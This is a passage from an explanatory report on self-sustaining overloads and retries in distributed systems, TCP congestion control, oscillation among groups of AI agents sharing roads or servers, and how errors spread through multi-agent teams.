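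How much difference this made is debatable. Herrin (2021), in *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, points out that Facebook was down as soon as its data centres lost contact with each other, whatever happened to the routes. Herrin says a similar rule did more harm inside the company, because Facebook's internal DNS also stopped answering when it was cut off, and almost everything else depended on it. This fits Facebook's account, in which the loss of DNS broke many of the tools engineers would normally have used to investigate.

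The engineers also lost both their usual remote access and the separate network they kept for emergencies, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Security precautions delayed the repair further, because they make the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considered the precautions worthwhile, since it needs protection every day and expects such an outage very rarely.

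Once the backbone was working, Facebook's engineers increased the load step by step. Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had practised this in regular drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but none had included the backbone.

Meanwhile, phones and computers around the world kept trying to look up Facebook's addresses. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, which saw stray DNS traffic rise by 40 percent worldwide. The extra traffic slowed other organisations' networks.

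### Metastable failure

Facebook's service recovered soon after the backbone did, but Amazon's server manager stayed down for three hours after the database had returned. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for failures like Amazon's. A metastable failure is an overload that keeps itself going after the event that started it has ended. The starting event is called the trigger, and the feedback loop that keeps the overload going is called the sustaining effect.

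In the server manager's case, the missing DNS record was the trigger, and the sustaining effect was the cycle of attempts that expired in the queue and went back into it. The ARPANET outage of 1980 also fits the definition, because the three updates kept replacing each other long after the faulty hardware had produced them.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes three states a system can be in. In a stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from any temporary overload by itself. In a vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure.

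Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they cost less. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can handle 300 requests a second. The operator puts a cache in front of it, which stores recent answers and handles 90 percent of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity. The requests time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache, and the database stays overloaded.

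Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, at companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Spotify. Four of them were among the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs helped trigger about 45 percent of the failures, and sudden increases in load helped trigger about 35 percent. Retries, in which a program repeats a failed request, sustained more than half of the failures.

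Staff reduced the load directly in over 55 percent of the cases, for instance by rejecting some requests. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues used such measures as one sign of a metastable failure. Some of the reports were also too vague for them to be sure.

The sustaining effect can also reduce a system's capacity instead of adding to its load. Huang and colleagues describe one such case at Twitter, using inside information. Programs regularly pause to clear unused data from memory. As the queue of requests grew, there was more data to sort through, so the pauses took longer, the work slowed down and the queue grew further. A test at peak load on a busy day started this loop. Success rates stopped falling only after engineers had cut the load several times, and they stayed below target until the engineers restarted the service.

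### How retries keep an overload going

To show how retries can prolong an outage, Huang and colleagues describe a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machines temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, users' programs repeat them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other work ends, the capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep failing.

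A fuller example, again with invented numbers, shows why the retries don't die away. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second. When more than that arrive, it uses some of its capacity on requests that time out, and answers only 600 a second. Users send 900 new requests a second, and their programs retry a failed request up to three times, one second apart.

Normally all 900 succeed. Then, for a single second, 1,100 new requests arrive:

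| Second | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 600 |
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 2 | 900 | 800 | 1,700 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,271 | 2,171 | 600 |
| Eventually | 900 | 1,598 | 2,498 | 600 |

The surge ends after one second, but the service now answers 300 fewer requests each second than users send, so the number of retries at first grows by 300 a second. From second 3, some requests fail for the fourth time and the programs stop retrying them, so the growth slows.

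It stops when the programs abandon 300 requests a second. That is a third of the 900 new ones. If every attempt fails with the same probability f, a request fails all four times with probability f⁴, so

f⁴ = 1/3, which gives f ≈ 0.76

Only 24 percent of attempts then succeed. The service answers 600 attempts a second, so it must be receiving about 600 / 0.24 = 2,500. That is two and a half times what it can handle, even though its users' actual demand is below its capacity.

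If the retries stop, only the 900 new requests a second are left, which is below 1,000, so the service is no longer overloaded and answers them all. Reducing retries from three to one is not enough. With one retry, f² = 1/3, so f is about 0.58 and the service still receives about 1,420 attempts a second.

The operator may have no control over users' programs and may have to turn requests away. At the edge of overload there are 1,000 attempts, of which 600 succeed, so f is 0.4. Each new request then leads to an average of

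1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ = 1.624

attempts. The overload can sustain itself only if new requests exceed 1,000 / 1.624, or about 616 a second. The operator has to turn away almost a third of the 900 until the retries have died away, and can then accept all of them again. (This assumes that turning a request away costs nothing and that the user's program doesn't retry it.) An operator who turns away only a tenth will see no lasting recovery and may conclude that the method doesn't work. Huang and colleagues note that engineers who don't understand the loop have difficulty judging how far to reduce the load, which makes outages longer.

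They also give a formula for a load at which no trigger can cause a metastable failure:

safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity)

In the example, three retries can multiply the load by four, and overload cuts capacity from 1,000 requests a second to 600, a factor of 1.67. The formula therefore gives a safe load of 1,000 / (4 × 1.67), or 150 requests a second. This is far stricter than the limit of 616 because the formula assumes that both effects reach their worst at the same time. At 150 new requests a second they wouldn't, since even the overloaded service could answer 600. The formula is more useful as a warning about unlimited retries, for which it gives a safe load of zero.

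There is some evidence that spare capacity helps a system recover from overload, though few companies would pay for as much idle equipment as this example had. In one incident in the survey, a database running at only 10 to 30 percent of its capacity went through a large surge and many retries, then recovered by itself when the surge ended.

Removing retries would also cause problems. If a network loses one message in a thousand, resending it fixes the loss and adds almost nothing to the load. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) lists retries among the ordinary methods engineers use to make systems resilient. It proposes using mathematical models and simulations to find the conditions under which a particular service becomes vulnerable.

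### The congestion collapse of 1986

Retries caused problems on the internet long before cloud computing. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was the first in a series of "congestion collapses". Van Jacobson, who later studied synchronized timers with Floyd, explained the cause and the cure in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

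Computers on the internet send most data using the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends a packet if its acknowledgement takes too long. The time limit was usually twice the average time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. Jacobson calculated that this limit could handle loads of up to 30 percent of the network's capacity. Above that, delays vary so much that many senders resend packets that are only waiting in a queue. The copies join the same queue and delay everything behind them.

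A queue that feeds itself grows exponentially. In Jacobson's simple model, its length in one interval is

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

where N stands for newly arriving traffic, and γ for the effect of what was left over from the interval before, including the retransmissions it causes. If γ is greater than 1, the queue multiplies by about γ in each interval. Senders therefore have to reduce their traffic at least as fast as the queue grows, and reducing it by a fixed amount each time would eventually be too slow.

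Jacobson and Mike Karels, who worked at Berkeley, changed several of the rules that senders follow:

- The timer takes account of how much the delay varies, so it no longer mistakes a slow packet for a lost one as often.
- If a sender has to transmit the same packet repeatedly, it waits exponentially longer each time, for instance one second, then two, then four.
- A sender limits how many packets it has in transit. When one is lost, it halves the limit. As long as none are lost, it raises the limit by one packet per round trip.
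- A sender that is starting or restarting begins with a single packet and works up from there.

The increase is deliberately slow. Jacobson warned that if a sender raised its rate as sharply as it cut it, the rate would oscillate wildly, because a network fills up much more easily than it empties.

These rules need no new control messages. On most paths, damage rarely causes packet loss, so a lost packet almost always means that a queue somewhere was full. Every sender gets this signal automatically, from any network, without knowing who else is sending.

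Jacobson used four pairs of computers that shared one slow link to test the rules for adjusting the limit. Under the old rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions, and a quarter of the link's capacity went to packets that had already arrived. Under the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions. Total traffic swung up and down for about 20 seconds and then settled at what the link could carry. Jacobson had chosen the conditions to cause congestion, but noted that ordinary connections between computers at Berkeley and MIT had had the same problem.

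The new rules couldn't guarantee each sender a fair share, and a computer that ignored them could still crowd out the others. Jacobson thought routers would have to deal with this by dropping more of that computer's packets. The solution is still in use, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by the American research network ESnet.

Waiting longer before each retry would help the overloaded service in the worked example with the one-second surge, but not with a sustained one. If the 500 failed requests came back over ten seconds instead of all at once, they would add 50 attempts a second to the usual 900, which the service could handle. But if the surge lasts long enough that the service is still overloaded when the delayed retries come due, the attempts settle at the same 2,500 a second, because waiting delays the retries without reducing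 their number. A TCP sender that halves its limit also holds back new data, whereas users of a website keep arriving however long the earlier ones are waiting.

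## Do AI agents that share a resource also move in step?

TCP senders could relieve congestion because they all followed the same rules for backing off, but AI agents have no such rules. An agent choosing between two busy servers must guess what the others will do, and copies of one model may all make the same guess. Experiments from 2026 show that groups of agents swing between two options, much as the ARPANET's traffic did. They also show a failure that the ARPANET didn't have, in which nearly all the agents stay on the crowded option while the other is almost empty.

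### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents the same commute. Every morning each agent chose one of two identical roads without seeing the others' choices. If n of the N agents took a road, the trip on it lasted

20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road with everybody on it takes 100. If a share p of the agents takes one of the roads, the average trip for the whole group is

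60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes

Each decision was a separate request to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The request explained the rules, listed the agent's own roads and travel times for the last five days, and told it to consider how other drivers might react. It also had space for a traffic broadcast, and only this differed between the four versions of the experiment. Ezaki and colleagues ran each version ten times for 60 days, and left out the first five days when they calculated the results:

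| Broadcast | Agents changing road each day | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 66% | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 71% | 64 |
| The same tip with a warning | 7% | 95 |

Without a broadcast, the agents oscillated. One run started with 21 agents on the first road and 29 on the second, and the next day the split reversed. Then all 29 agents on the slower road left it, while 19 of the other 21 stayed where they were, so the split became 2 to 48. The first road had gone from 8 percentage points above an even share to 46 below. The group's gain was almost 6, and any gain above 1 makes swings grow. The agents knew nothing about each other's choices, and each reacted to its own slow trip, as a bather in the hostel reacts to cold water.

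Yesterday's travel times reduced the swings, and the bare tip reduced them further even though it contained less information. With both, the average trip rose to 80 minutes and all five groups oscillated. None of the broadcasts did as well as having each of the 50 drivers toss a coin, which would give an average trip of 60.8 minutes.

Simpler programs also oscillate in this game. Ezaki and colleagues ran it with learning programs that kept an estimate of each road's travel time and usually chose the faster road. The programs' trips averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast and 91 minutes with a broadcast of yesterday's travel times. The broadcast therefore made these programs less steady, although it steadied GPT-5.4-mini.

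### The warning that emptied a road

The fourth broadcast warned the agents in one sentence that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. About 96 percent of the agents then took the other road, day after day. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed only 26 minutes.

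The warning prevented the rush it predicted. Agents avoided the recommended road, so it stayed empty, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and none escaped. In the run whose explanations they analysed, 89 percent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. (What a model gives as its reason may not be how it reached its choice.)

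Making the agents take turns to decide can stop oscillation, but it would not have helped here because hardly any of them were going to move. Replacing the warning with travel times did help, though not at once. On day 31, when the researchers made the change, at least 96 percent of the agents took the empty road and filled it, and the average trip still took 94 minutes or more. The swings then shrank, and the average for days 36 to 50 was between 67 and 74 minutes. An operator who corrected a misleading notice and looked only at the first day might conclude that the correction had failed.

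Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all of them or none. When 12 of the 50 received the warning and the other 38 received travel times, the average trip took 63.5 minutes. About 70 percent of agents that saw travel times chose the road that had been emptier, compared with 4 percent of those that saw the warning. If both kinds of agent keep to these habits, the share on the emptier road is

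(38 × 0.695 + 12 × 0.038) / 50 ≈ 0.54

which is close to half. This would give an average of 60.2 minutes, so the real groups were less balanced than the calculation suggests. They also did barely better than groups in which everyone got the bare tip. The result is still useful because all 50 agents ran the same model, so it was the difference in what they read that made them choose differently.

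### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20. Six groups saw travel times, and six saw the tip with the warning. Both sets of groups averaged 62 minutes, which is the average expected if all 20 people in a group chose by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the warning.

Some people usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the session, so about half of each group took the recommended road. Of 100 agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they were told to consider other drivers' reactions and the people weren't. The people also earned a bonus for short trips.

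In 24 further groups, another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the warning:

| Agents in a group of 20 | Average trip, whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

When there were many agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This almost balanced the traffic in groups with ten agents, but five people are too few to balance 15 agents. Even if all five take the empty road, the average trip still takes 70 minutes, and the real groups came within a minute of that.

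The agents' trips then took almost twice as long as the people's. Ezaki and colleagues point out that if agents choose for clients who bear the consequences, a good group average could hide a loss for every client. They also caution that groups needing more people filled up first, so the three kinds of group may have differed in other ways.

### Other models, other wording

How badly the warning worked depended on the model and on how much reasoning it did:

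| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Groups locked onto one road by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 64.4 | 94.8 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 0 of 5 |
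| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.6 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |

Reasoning stopped GPT-5.4-mini from locking onto one road but made GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, do so. At its default setting of medium reasoning, Luna crowded one road even when it received only the tip. A newer model or more reasoning therefore won't always prevent the problem.

The zeros for Claude are also less reassuring than they look. Ezaki and colleagues counted a group as locked only if, among other conditions, no more than 20 percent of its agents changed road each day. Three of the five Claude groups exceeded this limit by less than one percentage point, and their trips were nearly as slow as those of the locked groups.

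The exact wording of the warning also mattered. One paraphrase locked all three groups that received it, while another locked none, although trips in those groups still averaged 83 minutes.

The format of the information can matter as much as the wording. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 agents moved around a circle. At each step, an agent read the others' positions relative to its own and chose to go forward, go back or do neither. Nobody told the agents to line up, and they gained nothing by it.

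Some groups read a summary of six numbers that described the overall pattern. Others read a histogram, a list of how many agents were in each of 24 sections of the circle. One version labelled each section by its midpoint and the other by its boundaries. The researchers also varied the coupling, which is how far a single choice moved an agent. The table gives the number of groups, out of six, that had gathered closely together after 100 steps:

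| Model and coupling | Six-number summary | Histogram with midpoints | Histogram with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, weaker | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, stronger | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, weaker | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, stronger | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The summary leaves out detail that the histograms include, so some of the difference may come from that missing detail. But presentation also has an effect, since GPT made different choices when the researchers showed it the same 48 situations in both histogram versions, with identical counts. They haven't yet tested whether presentation alone determines if a whole group moves in step.

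These agents shared no capacity and faced no penalty for lining up, so the circle can't be used to measure how much harm alignment does. It shows that results from one model and one format may not hold for another model or format. Even rearranging a status page could change how a group of agents reacts to it.

### A server that comes back

In November, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) switched from studying roads to studying simulated servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. If a server received more jobs than it could process, it rejected the excess at random.

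In one test, both servers worked throughout, and the agents saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the last round. All 16 GPT-6 Luna agents chose server A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, which had room for two, and the remaining eight then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents couldn't see the counts, those that A had rejected mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

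The main experiment was about recovery. Server A failed and came back, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed A as down. In one version, Luna missed 61 percent of its deadlines. Adding a 69-word explanation that A might recover cut the share to 7 percent.

Telling agents that A had recovered created a new problem. The researchers set up a final round in which nine jobs remained and the servers had room for eight. They showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to A. Almost every agent running Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 then chose A, which could take only six jobs, and B stood idle. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

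Identical agents that can't communicate could do better by choosing at random. If each picked A with probability 0.74, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. The Haiku agents all still chose A when told that nine of them were competing.

Giving each agent a different number did help two of the models. The numbers were random values between 0 and 1, and the agents got no instructions for using them:

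| Model | Jobs completed with no number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns come from the same set of numbers, each used equally often, and Sol and Gemini chose A at about the same rate in both. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have shown no difference between the arrangement that worked and the one that didn't.

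Crowding doesn't always waste anything. Suppose that n jobs remain, the servers can process a and b jobs per round, and h rounds are left. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs that miss the deadline needlessly is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

In the final round this is 8 − 6 = 2. With one more round it would be 9 − 9 = 0, because A could finish everything in time alone. Haiku's results matched the formula in all four settings the researchers tried.

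### Does mixing models help?

The hostel's bathers got closer to the right temperature on average when their taps differed. The obvious equivalent for AI agents is to use several different models. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) traces the idea to the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide independently whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. In classic simulations, simple programs with varied strategies kept attendance near the bar's capacity. When the programs reasoned alike, the bar was overcrowded one night and half empty the next.

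Language models are bad at giving different answers from each other, even when told to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour, and told them that they would succeed only if another player gave a different answer. Two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people. Pairing different models lowered the rate, but not to the human level. Results varied widely among the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 percent of the time, and copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93 percent.

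Models from different companies can also share habits. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each of four agents decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did better the closer participation came to a third. Each agent's instructions included an identification code. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read the code as a number and take part if it was in the lowest third of the possible range.

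This works well if every agent has its own random code. When all four agents shared a code, about nine in ten groups were unanimous, compared with about one in five if the agents had chosen independently. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently still left more than 60 percent of groups unanimous. Given the same codes, Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91 to 95 percent of cases. Mixing these models in a group would probably help little, although Ezaki and colleagues didn't test this.

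*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) mixed two models, though both came from Google. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Flash-Lite. In groups of 11, the agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Those on the less crowded side won a point, and the others lost one.

Suppose that Flash-Lite agents lean towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and that Pro agents choose the opposite side with probability q. The Pro agents win as long as they are too few to turn that side into the majority. The two pulls balance when the Pro agents' share of the group is

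f = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With the measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, this is 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The results roughly matched this. A single Pro agent did better than the others by 0.11 points per round, which could be chance. Two or three had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33 points.

Chong and colleagues also measured how much the vote swung, on a scale where coin tosses score 1. Groups of only Pro agents scored 2.6, groups with six Pro agents scored 1.6, groups with one to three Pro agents scored between 0.89 and 0.97, and groups of only Flash-Lite agents scored 1.0. Replacing most of the Pro agents with the weaker Flash-Lite reduced the swings to about the level of coin tosses, and replacing all of them did not reduce the swings further. No group had more than three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

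### Johnson's seven small models

Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity can do harm. Seven agents ran six small models, the largest of which had 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in leading models. In each round, every agent decided whether to use a resource that could serve C of them, and the resource overloaded if more than C did.

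Each model read the number of users in recent rounds and predicted the next number. The experiment's software turned this into a probability, F, that demand would stay within capacity. An agent then used the resource with probability

p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

where p is the agent's disposition. At 1 it follows the forecast, and at 0 it does the opposite. In some versions the agents learned by adjusting p.

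Diverse agents that learned overloaded the resource more often than the study's simplest population when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less often when it was above half. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run identical cheap software on the vehicles, but should invest in diverse models and learning if it has five stations.

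The simplest population had a large advantage, however. Johnson labels it as identical language models, but built each of its agents to use the resource with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other agents knew neither figure. To see how much this matters, compare seven agents that use C/N with seven that toss a fair coin. The chance of an overload in any round is:

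| Capacity | Agents that use C/N | Agents that toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The coin-tossers are identical and never learn, but they also do worse than the simplest population below half capacity and better above it. Much of Johnson's crossover may therefore come from the information the simplest population had, rather than from diversity or learning. Counting only overloads also makes agents that leave capacity unused look better than they are. The coin-tossers average 3.5 users even when there is room for five, and Johnson's most sophisticated population also stayed at about three or four.

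Johnson's other results favor diversity more. Among the populations that learned, the one with identical models did worst when capacity was scarce, because all seven agents could move together. This is a fairer comparison, since neither population knew the right probability. But Johnson calculated the result for identical models instead of running them. The diverse agents also started with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variety of models may not fully explain their better result.

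Mixing models seems likely to help when they respond differently to the same information, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will. No experiment has yet put models from different companies together on the two roads or the two servers. The evidence for giving agents different *inputs* is more direct, though the effect also depends on the model. Private numbers helped Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but not Haiku. In Chong and colleagues' game, private numbers reduced agreement among the Pro agents when a group had two or six of them, but not three, and gave them no clear advantage over Flash-Lite.

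### How much the games leave out

Oscillation passes this report's test for carrying over to AI agents. The agents shared a limited supply, overreacted and moved at the same time, and their behavior oscillated. But only the overreaction came from the models. The researchers built the shared supply into the games and made every agent decide at the same moment.

These games were simpler than most working systems, where agents start their jobs at different times and a load balancer often chooses the server for them. Large swings are also easier with two options than with 50, at least if each agent can check only a few, as in Keshvadi's simulations of path selection. In most of these games, each decision was a fresh request with only a short history. An agent with a longer memory might notice that the empty road stayed empty, although GPT-5.4-mini still locked onto one road in all five runs in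 which it saw its full history.

For these reasons, the games probably exaggerate how often agents would swing together, but they may understate the damage when it happens. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, a crowded road gets slower but never closes, and the number of drivers stays at 50. The simulated servers process their full quota no matter how many requests they turn away. On a real service, retries of rejected requests could add enough load to turn a swing into a cascade.

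## Do errors grow or shrink as they pass between AI agents?

The agents on the two roads affected each other only through traffic. Agents that work as a team also read each other's output, so one agent's mistake can reach all the others. In experiments, errors of general knowledge mostly became less serious as agents revised each other's work, though the revisions also removed some true statements. But a false notice, which the agents had few ways to check, spread through whole teams.

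### What a handoff can do to an error

A router either rejects a neighbour's route or passes it on almost unchanged, whereas a language model rewrites what it reads. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes: the receiving agent repeats the sender's mistake, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Agreeing with the sender therefore helps or harms depending on whether the sender was right. The researchers built a program that predicts from a team's logs whether the team's final answer is wrong. Treating messages from correct and mistaken senders differently raised the program's score by about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

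The amplification factor is the amount of error after a step divided by the amount before it. Errors grow if the factor is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Suppose a draft with 10 false claims passes through five agents. If the factor is 1.2 at each step, the final version has 10 × 1.2⁵, or about 25, false claims. If the factor is 0.8, the final version has about 3.

Errors may never fade completely, because each agent can add some of its own. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, describe this with a simple formula. If each agent keeps a fraction α of the errors it receives and adds b new ones, the number settles at

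b / (1 − α)

With α at 0.8 and one new error per agent, a long chain ends up with five errors, however many it started with.

### Three agents in a row

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. Software split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a "hallucination score" between 0 and 1, based on a comparison with reference facts and another language model's judgement. A higher score means more unsupported content, but it isn't simply the share of false claims.

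In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, which is an amplification factor of 0.64 for the whole chain. Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Error weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
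| Error strengthened | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the score without correcting anything, and the agents also lost some true claims. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. If error is defined as one minus accuracy, it rose from 0.211 to 0.231, and the amplification factor is 1.10, not 0.64, which means errors grew slightly instead of shrinking.

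The order of the models also makes the result hard to interpret. The averages for each model match the averages for each position exactly, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the models placed later make fewer errors in any position.

Another test tried all six orders. Chains that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. Both GPT-5.3 scores are better than the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first, so it seems to have benefited from reading the other models' drafts. But these are only final scores, so errors may still have grown along a chain that began with Llama.

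### Why a second reader can help

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that language models often failed to correct an error in their own text that they did correct when it came from outside. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested, and was still 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger ones. The models also produced far more phrases that signal a correction when the error came from outside.

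A team benefits from this only if its members check each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task, all with the same computing budget. Teams in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Teams whose members worked separately, with a program that just joined their answers, made 4.6 percent more.

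The study also gives much larger "error amplification" figures, 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, not how many times more mistakes a team makes. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failed tasks to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for agents that work separately, and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other structures.

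Even the 1.18 figure doesn't measure how errors spread, because agents that never read each other's work can't pass errors to each other. Their errors reach the final answer because no one checks for them.

### A false notice that reached everyone

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error, a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a different data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it, even where the team included a reviewer. Where all the agents read every message, this took at most three steps.

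Their model of the spread resembles models of infectious disease. In each round:

- an agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability δ;
- an agent that hasn't adopted it does so with probability β for each affected colleague whose output it reads.

An agent that reads m affected colleagues therefore adopts the error with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In teams where all agents read one another, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37, which means that one affected colleague persuades an agent 37 percent of the time. Three together do so 75 percent of the time. The model treats the three as independent, although they may all be repeating the same notice.

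While few agents have the error, and if each agent reads k others, the number affected multiplies in each round by about

1 − δ + βk

The error spreads if βk is greater than δ. In a team of six agents who all read each other, k is 5. With the fitted values, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the growth factor 1 + βk − δ is about 2.8. If the agents were sceptical enough to lower β to 0.1 and careful enough to raise δ to 0.6, the factor would be 0.9 and the error would die out.

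The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 for every team structure, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it. This matters more than the threshold, which is of little use for a one-way chain. The error can't multiply there because no message returns to its sender, but each agent can still pass it to the next. In the chain that Xie and colleagues fitted, the error reached 92 percent coverage.

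The errors in this experiment differed in kind from those in *Hallucination Cascade*, which may explain why the results seem opposite. A language model's training data covers DNA well enough for the model to recognise a false claim about it, but contains nothing that contradicts a notice about one company's data source. The notice also came from the standing instructions, which an agent is supposed to follow. The experiment shows how far a false premise can spread when it comes from an authoritative source, but an ordinary mistake would probably spread less.

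Late corrections leave more work to redo. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at the second step came after 1.0 "polluted rounds" on average, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. They also argue that errors become harder to correct with time, but this measure counts the faulty work done before the correction, so it would rise with time even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones.

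Hostile instructions can travel between agents along the same paths as honest mistakes.

### Where the error enters

Two of the six frameworks have a supervisor that assigns work to the other agents. When Xie and colleagues planted the notice with the supervisor, the infection rate was 100 percent in both. When they planted it with a worker, the rate was 9.7 percent in one and 15.9 percent in the other, because the error could reach the other workers only through the supervisor.

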